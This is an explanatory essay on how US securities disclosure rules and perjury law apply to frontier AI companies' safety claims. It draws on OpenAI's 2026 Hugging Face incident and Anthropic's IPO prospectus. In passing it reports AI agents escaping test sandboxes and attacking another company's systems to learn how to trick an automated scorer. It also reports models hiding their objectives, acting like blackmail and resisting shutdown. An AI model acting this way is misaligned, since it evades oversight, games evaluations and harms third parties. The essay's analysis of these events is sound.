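# Securities disclosure and sworn testimony as checks on AI companies' safety claims

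## Which statements about AI safety can have legal consequences?

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, make many public claims about safety, including the risks of their systems and how they test, limit and manage them. When such a claim misleads, the US laws most likely to apply are securities law and perjury law, both of which are older than the technology. Securities law punishes companies that deceive people who buy or sell their shares, and it lets those people sue. Perjury law punishes witnesses who knowingly lie under oath. Neither exists to make AI safe, and a false claim about a dangerous system can fall outside both.

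Outsiders can seldom check a safety claim themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much they depend on the company making the claim.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intruders were AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI was running them through ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company had put them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in this case had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned an internal service for installing software packages into a message board, then exploited flaws in that service to get online.

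The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to the contractor's summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and July 13, and 700 joined the attack.

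OpenAI did not notice the attack at the time. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19. Staff traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents on July 20, and the company disclosed this publicly on July 21.

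OpenAI says an internal team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, that responders traced it to the agents, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The public learned all this in August, when OpenAI published it.

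The outside investigators could fill only some of the gaps. OpenAI set the period they examined, and Greenblatt explains that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of the company's own inquiry. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the report refused to call it independent, because OpenAI could redact text and decline to invite anyone next time.

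That objection is a serious one, but even this narrow access led to a correction. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

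### Four kinds of safety claim

OpenAI's posts about the break-in contain statements of present fact, promises, opinions and forecasts. Securities law treats each differently.

| Kind of claim | Example from OpenAI's August post | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | The company requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning during certain training and tests | No such requirement existed on the day of the post |
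| Promise | The company will go on sharing what it learns | The company had no intention of doing so |
| Opinion | The incident was a "warning shot" | The company did not think so, or left out facts that undercut the opinion |
| Forecast | Many other developers' models will soon be as capable | The company did not believe it, or knew it had no reasonable basis |

A broken promise is fraud only if the company never meant to keep it, which is hard for an investor to prove without internal messages. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A company that called its monitoring effective without ever testing it would risk misleading investors in this way. Forecasts get the most protection. A 1995 statute shields many forecasts by listed companies if they come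 with meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

Companies' actual statements are often harder to classify. OpenAI wrote in August that staff who receive its most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a statement of present fact about staff instructions, although it sounds like a promise about the next emergency, and it would be false if nobody had given those instructions. Other claims are factual but vague. OpenAI also wrote that it was investing "significantly more" computing power in monitoring, and a court might well dismiss that as puffery, meaning corporate optimism on which no reasonable investor relies.

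The setting affects which kinds of claim a company makes. Blog posts mix all four kinds. System cards, which companies publish alongside new models, consist largely of facts about past tests, plus opinions on what the results mean. Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement (Form S-1). The main part of that statement, the prospectus, combines facts about the business with risk factors, a list of what could make the investment lose value. At congressional hearings, legislators tend to ask executives about the future and get opinions and forecasts in reply. In a deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, the questions tend to be about past facts instead, such as dates, documents and who knew what.

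### What an accuser has to show

Rule 10b-5 is the broadest federal rule against securities fraud. The rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, bans untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. The deception must occur "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security." Whether a safety claim creates liability under this rule depends mostly on five questions, which are also useful for comparing the rule with other laws.

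**Was the claim false or misleading?** In its post of July 21, OpenAI wrote, "Our benchmarks run in a highly isolated environment." The sentence goes on to name an exception, the service for installing packages, and the post describes an escape through that service. Nobody who read the whole post could have believed that the isolation had held. If OpenAI had published only those eight words in June, they would have been at best a half-truth, because one of its teams had by then seen an agent get online from an environment that the company meant to keep closed. Saying nothing at all is safer, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that a pure omission, one that makes no other statement misleading, does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misstatements.

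**Was it material?** A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably weigh it in deciding whether to buy or sell. Public safety counts only so far as it affects the value of the shares, so a failure that endangers strangers but costs the company little may not qualify. A defence lawyer would now find it much harder than before July 2026 to argue that the design of a sandbox is a technical detail of no interest to shareholders. In August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, was still on hold, and that securing its systems had come at significant cost. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company that week, according to Axios, and California sued it in November.

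**What did the speaker know?** Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness about whether the statement is true. Carelessness is not enough. Scienter may be the hardest element to prove against a large AI company, because the people who write its safety claims are often not the people who monitor its agents. OpenAI wrote that the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5, although another team had seen some of it in May. Courts usually ask what the person who made or approved a statement knew. Most are reluctant to find scienter by combining one employee's knowledge with another employee's statement. Poor internal communication can therefore work as a defence, even when the claim is about how well the company manages danger.

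An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must have relied on the false statement and lost money because of it. For widely traded shares, the Supreme Court made reliance easier to prove in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Courts may presume that the market price reflects all public statements, so that anyone who bought at that price relied on them indirectly. A buyer of unlisted shares generally has to prove that they personally relied on the statement.

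The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce Rule 10b-5 through civil cases, and the Justice Department can do so through criminal ones. Neither has to prove that an investor relied on the statement. Private suits are open only to people who bought or sold the securities. The Ninth Circuit's *Introductory Comment* on these cases explains that private plaintiffs cannot sue someone who merely helped with the deception. Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, could not sue under Rule 10b-5 over a false claim about OpenAI's sandboxes unless it had traded OpenAI's shares, and the same limit applies to users and bystanders.

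### One sentence in three places

A hypothetical company states, "We test our agents in an isolated environment." A month earlier, one of its engineering teams had watched agents reach the internet from that environment. The team fixed the flaw it found but did not look for others or tell any executives.

If a listed company publishes the sentence in a blog post, people who bought shares afterward can try to sue under Rule 10b-5 once the truth comes out and the price falls. They can probably show that the sentence was misleading, and perhaps that it was material. They are likely to fail on scienter, because the writer did not know it was misleading. Their case is much stronger if it emerges that the engineers reviewed the draft. If the company is private and is not selling shares, there may be no purchase or sale to connect with the post, in which case securities law does not apply. Consumer-protection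 agencies might still take an interest if the company was using the sentence to win customers.

If the sentence appears in a prospectus, the executives' ignorance no longer protects the company. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who bought the newly registered shares sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, without having to prove intent or, in most cases, reliance. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. Its lawyers would therefore probably rewrite the sentence before filing, to describe an environment "designed to" isolate agents and warn that the design might fail.

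Suppose the chief executive says the sentence under oath to a congressional committee. Perjury does not require anyone to have bought shares or lost money. It depends on whether the witness believed the statement was false and whether it was material to the committee's inquiry, and only the Justice Department can prosecute it. An executive who had not been told about the escape has not committed perjury, but one who had read the engineers' report faces a serious risk of prosecution. If the company is listed, that executive's testimony may also give investors who heard it a claim under Rule 10b-5.

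Perjury law does not cover unsworn conversations, and much of what executives tell Congress is unsworn. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to have one such conversation with Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, described a meeting in the senator's office with no public agenda.

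### Which companies are listed

By December 2026, most of the leading US developers were publicly traded. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta had been for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, began trading on June 12, 2026, after raising about $75 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*). Anthropic announced earlier in the year that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, and the Associated Press reported its stock market debut on November 19.

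OpenAI is the large exception. ABC News reported in June that it too had filed confidential IPO paperwork with the SEC (*OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September Altman postponed the listing to 2027, calling the present an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). Investors cannot sue under Section 11 over a confidential draft, because the section applies only once a registration statement has taken effect.

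Rule 10b-5 already applies to OpenAI because it covers the sale of any security, listed or not. When the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had raised more than $700 million from investors, it stressed that "there is no exemption from the anti-fraud provisions" for a company that is not public. OpenAI is now selling shares to private investors, seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

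A safety claim that helped to sell those shares could therefore support a fraud case, but the buyers would find it harder to win than Anthropic's shareholders would. Because the shares have no public market price to rely on, each buyer would have to prove that they relied on the claim itself. Investors in private rounds also often sign contracts saying that they relied only on the statements in the contract. An SEC case would not depend on the buyers' reliance or on those contracts.

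## What must a listed AI company tell investors about safety?

A listed company must keep publishing information about itself even when it isn't selling shares, which a private company such as OpenAI mostly doesn't have to do. But US law doesn't require a listed company to disclose everything material. It requires particular disclosures at particular times, and otherwise a company may usually stay quiet. "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading," the Supreme Court wrote in *Basic*. None of the disclosure requirements is specifically about AI.

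Most of the disclosure requirements are in Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the descriptive parts of a filing. According to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K*, these rules apply to registration statements, annual reports (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and reports of particular events (Form 8-K).

### Risk factors and known trends

Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares "speculative or risky" to buy. The SEC made this a formal requirement for all offerings in 1982 and extended it to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, according to a history of the rule in Corporate Compliance Insights. The rule discourages listing generic risks that could apply to any business. The company must explain how each risk affects it or its securities, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely the risk is.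 If the risk section runs past 15 pages, the company must add a short summary.

Item 303 covers management's discussion and analysis, the part of a filing in which executives explain the financial results. They must describe any known trend or uncertainty that is reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. Suppose a company's new model keeps escaping its test environment, and management expects to delay the launch by six months. In the risk factors, the company might warn that safety problems "could" delay its products. Item 303 would also require it to disclose the expected delay, because management already knows about it and roughly what it will cost.

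Investors can enforce this duty more easily at the IPO than afterward. Section 11 expressly covers the omission of a fact that the rules require in a registration statement, so buyers of newly registered shares could sue over a known safety problem missing from the prospectus. People who bought after a similar omission from a quarterly report would have to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can act on either omission. The limit on investors' suits comes from *Macquarie*, the 2024 ruling that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misstatements. Investors in that case complained that a company that stored heavy fuel oil had not discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel.

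### Reports after the listing

Listed companies file three quarterly reports a year. A legal summary on Mondaq gives the deadline as 40 days after the quarter ends for larger, established companies and 45 days for others. Each report updates the accounts and management's discussion, and must include any material changes to the company's risk factors. The chief executive and the finance chief each certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood. Anthropic's prospectus covered the third quarter of 2026, so its first regular report should be the annual report for that year, due by the end of March 2027.

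A company must file a Form 8-K, usually within four business days, after any of a fixed list of events, such as a major acquisition, a change of auditor or the departure of its chief executive. The list has no entry for a failed safety test, a dangerous new capability or an escaped AI agent. The closest entry, which the SEC added in 2023, is for material cybersecurity incidents. It fits AI accidents badly because it covers only unauthorized events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them.

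If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026, its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face's computers would not have met that definition by itself. The agents also exploited OpenAI's own package-installing service, which might have met it, but only if OpenAI judged the incident material. The four days would have started when OpenAI made that judgment, not when the break-in happened.

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, requires listed companies to promptly publish material information that would affect the value of their shares, except in unusual circumstances. Federal law imposes no such general duty. Only the exchange enforces Nasdaq's rule, and courts have generally refused to let investors sue over breaches. A company that buys back its own shares while withholding material news, good or bad, also risks an insider-trading case, as do executives who trade on what they know.

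### What SEC staff check

SEC staff can review a company's registration statement before it takes effect and send comment letters, which typically ask the company to clarify a statement, support it or add information. The company replies and amends the document. Anthropic went through the early rounds in private. When it announced its confidential draft on June 1, it said it would have the option to list "after the SEC completes its review," according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public*.

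SEC staff review a company's filings by reading documents. They do not test models or interview safety researchers, and a company cannot present the review as an endorsement. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus." After a company lists, the law requires the SEC to review its filings at least once every three years.

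Comment letters from SEC staff can show which safety claims the staff found vague or unsupported. The SEC publishes these letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so its letters should not appear before mid-December 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's S-1 (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for the same section of Meta's IPO filing.

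Length is a poor measure of candor about AI. Meta's filing dates from 2012, when the company was called Facebook and ran a social network. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, came second in Mills's comparison with 50,400 words. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business matters such as hiring, regulation and contracts for computing power.

The unusual passages concern the company's own models and mix reports of what has already happened with warnings about what might happen. The table separates the reports from the warnings, using passages that were quoted or summarized by Mills, Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and ABC News in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Alignment here means how well a model's goals match what its developers intended.

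| Subject | What Anthropic reported as fact | What it warned could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests | Models used inside the company could end up "operating outside of our intended controls" |
| Concealment | Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives | Its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline as a result" |
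| Reliance on AI | Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research | Misaligned models could undermine that research or introduce flaws into future models |
| Misuse | People have circumvented its safeguards, and its most capable models have shown abilities that could help makers of biological or chemical weapons | Misuse in biology could do even more harm than the AI-assisted cyberattacks seen so far |
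| Extinction | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

The reported facts expose Anthropic to more legal risk than the warnings do, because an investor can compare those facts with internal records. The account of the cybersecurity tests is the most specific. Mills describes one incident in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. This is also a safety claim, and it would be false if the company's investigators had found such evidence.

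In broader passages, Anthropic acknowledged that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. It also warned that its models' capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them, and that autonomous systems may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. It wrote that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate."

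The prospectus also contains favorable claims about safety. On the cover, Anthropic says that being a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. It also says that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally elect a majority of the directors, is meant to be independent and financially disinterested. (The founders hold just over half the votes on most other matters.) Both claims were still on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began.

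EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the prospectus's claim that Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A statement like this is easier to verify than a "commitment" to safety, since training schedules and security work leave records.

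### A warning added a week later

On November 2, Anthropic filed its first amendment, which mainly added third-quarter financial results but also included a new risk factor on AI that speeds up AI research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company wrote "we may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The definition comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published to explain how it manages the dangers of its models.

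The amendment appears to refer to the policy's AI research and development threshold, which is meant to trigger additional safety measures. Anthropic had clarified that threshold in April, after readers questioned earlier wording about AI doubling the rate of progress.

This may be the filing's most useful safety disclosure for investors. It concerns a threshold the company had already published, it rests on internal estimates that outsiders cannot see, and the word "imminently" gives a rough idea of timing. Rijo notes that a first amendment usually either answers SEC comments or updates the accounts, and he classes this one as an update. But new accounts alone don't explain a new warning about AI research. The comment letters may show whether SEC staff asked for the warning or Anthropic's lawyers decided that events since October required it.

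### What Anthropic's staff had said in September

Seven weeks before the S-1 became public, two people who worked at Anthropic described the danger much more bluntly. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned on September 8 after three years of such research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," as quoted in State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

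The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported the estimate alongside a mock list of risk factors for the coming IPO.

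Many headlines left out Hubinger's caveat that he considered the risk from current models low and was concerned about future systems able to improve themselves. His figure is also a personal judgment about an event with no precedent, and other researchers put the risk far lower. But he was not an outlier at Anthropic. Nolan notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

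The S-1's main sentence on extinction is much more guarded. Anthropic attributes the concern to people "within our organization" and to outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and industry participants. It gives no probability and does not say whether management agrees. In September, State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would turn the danger into regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. Much of the section does read that way. Ortutay quotes a passage in which Anthropic warns that inadequate safety measures could lead to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm." The prediction went too far in one respect, because Anthropic kept the extinction warning.

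An investor would struggle to show that the missing percentages deceived anyone, since both men had stated theirs publicly and newspapers had printed them. The lack of a plan may matter more to the business. If Anthropic expects to sell systems it does not yet know how to align, it may have to delay them or sell them at a risk it cannot measure. Hubinger's sentence conveys that problem more clearly than a general warning that safety work may fall behind.

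### Candid or evasive?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's S-1 plays the danger down "quite a lot" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats most alignment problems as routine. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it understates how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

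Mills concludes nearly the opposite. She calls the filing "unusually candid" and writes that no other company in modern history has gone to such existential extremes in an IPO document. Nolan describes the risk disclosures as perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public.

Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what its own people say elsewhere. Few companies preparing to sell shares volunteer that their products have broken into other people's computers or learned to hide their objectives, so Mills's judgment is hard to dispute on those points. Mowshowitz has the better argument about how large and how near the danger is. He reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop," or using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company says it would lose to rivals otherwise. Hubinger said self-improving AI was what he feared, and a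 week after the S-1, Anthropic told investors that its models might soon be speeding up research dramatically. Readers have to connect these statements themselves because the sentence on extinction does not mention the business plan.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the prospectus for presenting harms to the public only as possible costs to Anthropic. He notes that the company even lists its own frankness as a risk, because its statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation." Chakravorti directs business programs at Tufts University's Fletcher School and keeps a register of 103 AI risks, drawn from investigations, court cases and other reports. By his count, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second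 document, a "Public Risk Statement," covering harms to everyone else.

The omissions he describes come largely from the law. Item 105 requires a company to explain how a risk affects the company or its securities, and Anthropic did so. The omissions are greatest for the worst accidents. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so a disaster that destroyed the company would cost them the same whether or not it also killed a million people. A company writing a prospectus for shareholders therefore has no reason to distinguish between the two cases.

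Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically to its shareholders on how it has served its public purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti thinks Anthropic's disclosures of this kind describe effort rather than results. These disclosures could develop into something like the document he wants, but Regulation S-K does not set their contents.

### How other AI companies compare

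Large, diversified companies can disclose less about similar technology, partly because securities disclosure rules focus on the investment. If a safety failure forced Anthropic to withdraw its main model for three months, it could lose a large share of its revenue. Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising, could absorb the same failure much more easily. Even if the danger to the public were identical, the failure would be less material to Alphabet's shareholders, and Item 303 might not require Alphabet's executives to discuss it.

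In its annual report for 2023, Alphabet warned that its AI tools might have unintended effects on human rights, privacy, employment or other social concerns, and that lawsuits and reputational damage might follow. Meta's report for the same year listed harmful content, misinformation, bias, defamation and privacy among the risks of generative AI. These are mostly the risks of a consumer product. Both reports predate the large groups of autonomous agents that companies now run, so they are a better guide to the two companies' disclosure habits than to their present risks.

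SpaceX is a closer comparison, because it listed in the same year as Anthropic and develops frontier models through xAI. But its 38 pages of risk factors also had to cover rockets and satellites. Even if half of those pages had been about AI, that half would have been about a fifth as long as Anthropic's section.

### Proposals to shorten the filings

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wants companies to disclose fewer risks. In February 2026 he said they could then focus on risks "more distinctive to their business," as Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reported. He called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers." Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) reports that one of his ideas is for companies or the SEC to maintain a common list of risks that apply across industries. Anthropic's most informative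 passages would probably remain after that change, because few other companies could have written them.

Some responses go further. The US Chamber of Commerce wants protection from liability over events that would affect most companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objects that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how exposed each one is and what it plans to do. Nasdaq has asked the SEC to state in its rules that risk factors concern only the future. This could be the most damaging change to AI companies' disclosures, since it would give them a reason to leave out of their risk factors the past incidents that outsiders can best check.

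The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) also proposes letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single midyear report. Many companies that switched would probably keep publishing important financial information every quarter, at least at first, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Quarterly reporting dates from 1970, and investors are used to quarterly sales figures and would miss them. They are not used to getting safety information every quarter. If Anthropic switched and one of its models crossed a safety threshold in early April, the company might not have to update its risk factors until after the end of June. Under the current rules, it would have to update them in its May report if the change were material and the company knew of it before filing.

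## When does a risk warning mislead, and when does it shield the company?

Warnings like those in Anthropic's prospectus serve partly to protect the company that issues them. If a company has told investors about a danger that later hurts the share price, they will struggle to argue that it deceived them. But a warning usually describes something that hasn't happened yet. If a company writes that its AI agents "could" escape from a test environment when it knows that some already have, the warning itself may deceive investors.

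### When the risk has already happened

In *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court's example of a half-truth was a child who tells his parents he "had dessert" after eating an entire cake. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, which the department and the SEC filed in a 2024 Supreme Court case, applies the same idea to warnings. In its example, just after a wave of burglaries in a neighborhood, a realtor tells a buyer that a rise in crime could reduce a house's value there. The statement is true but misleads the buyer.

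The leading decisions on technology companies come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. It would probably hear appeals in suits against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. *In re Alphabet* (2021) concerned Google+, a social network since closed. Alphabet had warned in its annual report that concerns about its privacy practices "could damage our reputation." An internal review then found that a flaw had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers, and Alphabet left the warning unchanged in its next filings. The court held that investors had a plausible case, because a warning about what "could" happen is misleading when the company knows it has happened.

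Facebook's warnings concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained users' data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people took the quiz, but its maker also collected data on tens of millions of their friends. After *The Guardian* reported this in 2015, Facebook confirmed the misuse internally, told the firm to delete the data and did not disclose its findings. Facebook warned in its February 2017 annual report that misuse of data "could harm our business and reputation." Newspapers published the full story in March 2018. Facebook's shares fell almost 7% on the next trading day and nearly 18% within a week.

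In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over Facebook's warnings that misuse of data could harm the company, but dismissed claims over its warnings about security breaches and about whether the public would see its products as trustworthy. Facebook argued that the 2015 *Guardian* article had already made the misuse public. The court wrote that this argument "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew" (quoted in The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy Related Suit*, 2023). Facebook had told *The Guardian* only that it was investigating. Its disclosure of past hacking and phishing attacks did not help its case either, because the quiz involved neither.

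Both rulings came early in the suits, when a court asks only whether the investors' allegations would amount to a violation if true, so neither decided that fraud had occurred. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The SEC had sued Facebook on the same theory in 2019, and Facebook paid $100 million to settle.

Facebook appealed the investors' case to the Supreme Court, which heard the appeal in November 2024 and dismissed it later that month without deciding the question. *Navigating Risk Factor Disclosures* (Kocinski, 2025) explains that the dismissal left in place both the Ninth Circuit's rule and a split among the appeals courts.

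Most appeals courts accept that a risk warning can mislead investors about what has already happened, but they disagree about how much that event must have hurt the business. Judge Patrick Bumatay, who dissented in part from the *Facebook* ruling, would have dismissed the claims over the warnings because nobody alleged that Facebook knew the misuse would lead to immediate harm to its business or reputation. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly in 2017 about Globus Medical, a device maker. Globus had warned that losing distributors could reduce its sales when it had already dropped one, but the court dismissed the suit because investors had not shown that sales were suffering when Globus gave the warning.

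The Sixth Circuit went further in 2015. Yum! Brands, which owns fast-food chains, had warned about food safety after eight batches of its chicken in China allegedly tested positive for drug residues. The court doubted that reasonable investors would infer anything about a company's present operations from its risk factors. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2025), which backed Facebook in its appeal, defends this reading, arguing that such warnings are inherently about the future. Nasdaq's proposal to the SEC would add much the same idea to the rules.

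Kocinski calls the Ninth Circuit's approach the outlier, while the Department of Justice called the Sixth Circuit's decision the outlier. The department is right that few courts treat risk factors as purely about the future. The Ninth Circuit is harder on companies than some other courts are about whether the business must already be suffering for a warning to mislead.

This disagreement matters for AI because a serious safety failure may not harm the developer's business at first. Suppose an agent escapes, copies some files and is caught before any customer notices. In California, a company that keeps warning that an escape "could" harm its business takes a real legal risk. Elsewhere, it might successfully argue that the escape had not yet harmed its business.

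Even in California, a company does not have to list every past mishap. The department's counterexample is an announcement that next month's outdoor concert will be canceled if it rains. That announcement implies nothing about yesterday's weather. A court would ask whether a reasonable investor would take the warning to mean that no such event had happened, and whether that investor would care that one had.

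The rule gives Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, a strong reason to report as fact that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Under the same rule, if Anthropic met its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress before the IPO, its November 2 warning that it might soon do so would have been out of date in the final prospectus.

### What protects a forecast

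Warnings protect a company best when they accompany a forecast. Under a doctrine that judges developed, known as "bespeaks caution," a forecast does not mislead if the text around it gives specific reasons why it might prove wrong. The 1995 statute on listed companies' forecasts adds a safe harbor, with two separate defenses against private suits:

- The company identified the statement as a forecast and added meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. In the Ninth Circuit this defense works even if the speaker knew the forecast was false.
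- The investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Recklessness is not enough, even if the company gave no warnings.

The safe harbor excludes IPOs, so a company that predicts in its IPO prospectus that its next model will be ready by spring can rely only on the judge-made doctrine. If it repeats the prediction to investors a year later, it can also use the safe harbor. The SEC can bring a case over either prediction, because the safe harbor applies only to private suits.

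Neither protection covers statements of present fact. A company might write, "Our monitoring catches most escape attempts, and we expect it to catch nearly all of them by June." In a 2017 case against Quality Systems, which made software for medical records, the Ninth Circuit held that warnings about a forecast do not protect a factual claim made alongside it. Investors could therefore sue over the claim that monitoring catches most escape attempts, even if the forecast for June was protected.

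An outdated warning may not protect a forecast either. Harman, a maker of car electronics, gave optimistic forecasts for its navigation devices and warned in general terms about the market while obsolete stock was allegedly piling up. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit held that such warnings were not "meaningful" if they misled investors about what had already happened. A company that describes a past event as a future risk can therefore face a claim over the warning and lose its protection for the forecast.

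### Praise, opinions and silence

Courts often dismiss claims over a company's vague praise of itself, which they call puffery. The *Alphabet* judges dismissed claims over most of the company's other statements about privacy, which they saw as general commitments and aspirations. Courts often treat codes of conduct the same way. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaching its ethics code, and investors argued that the company had deceived them by promoting that code. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2017, holding that such a code is inherently aspirational. An AI company could make the same argument about much of its safety policy, but not about a statement that it had followed the policy.

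An opinion can turn out wrong without having been false when the speaker gave it. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court, ruling on the case, said that a sincere opinion could still mislead, for example if a company said it believed it was obeying the law without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the government disagreed.

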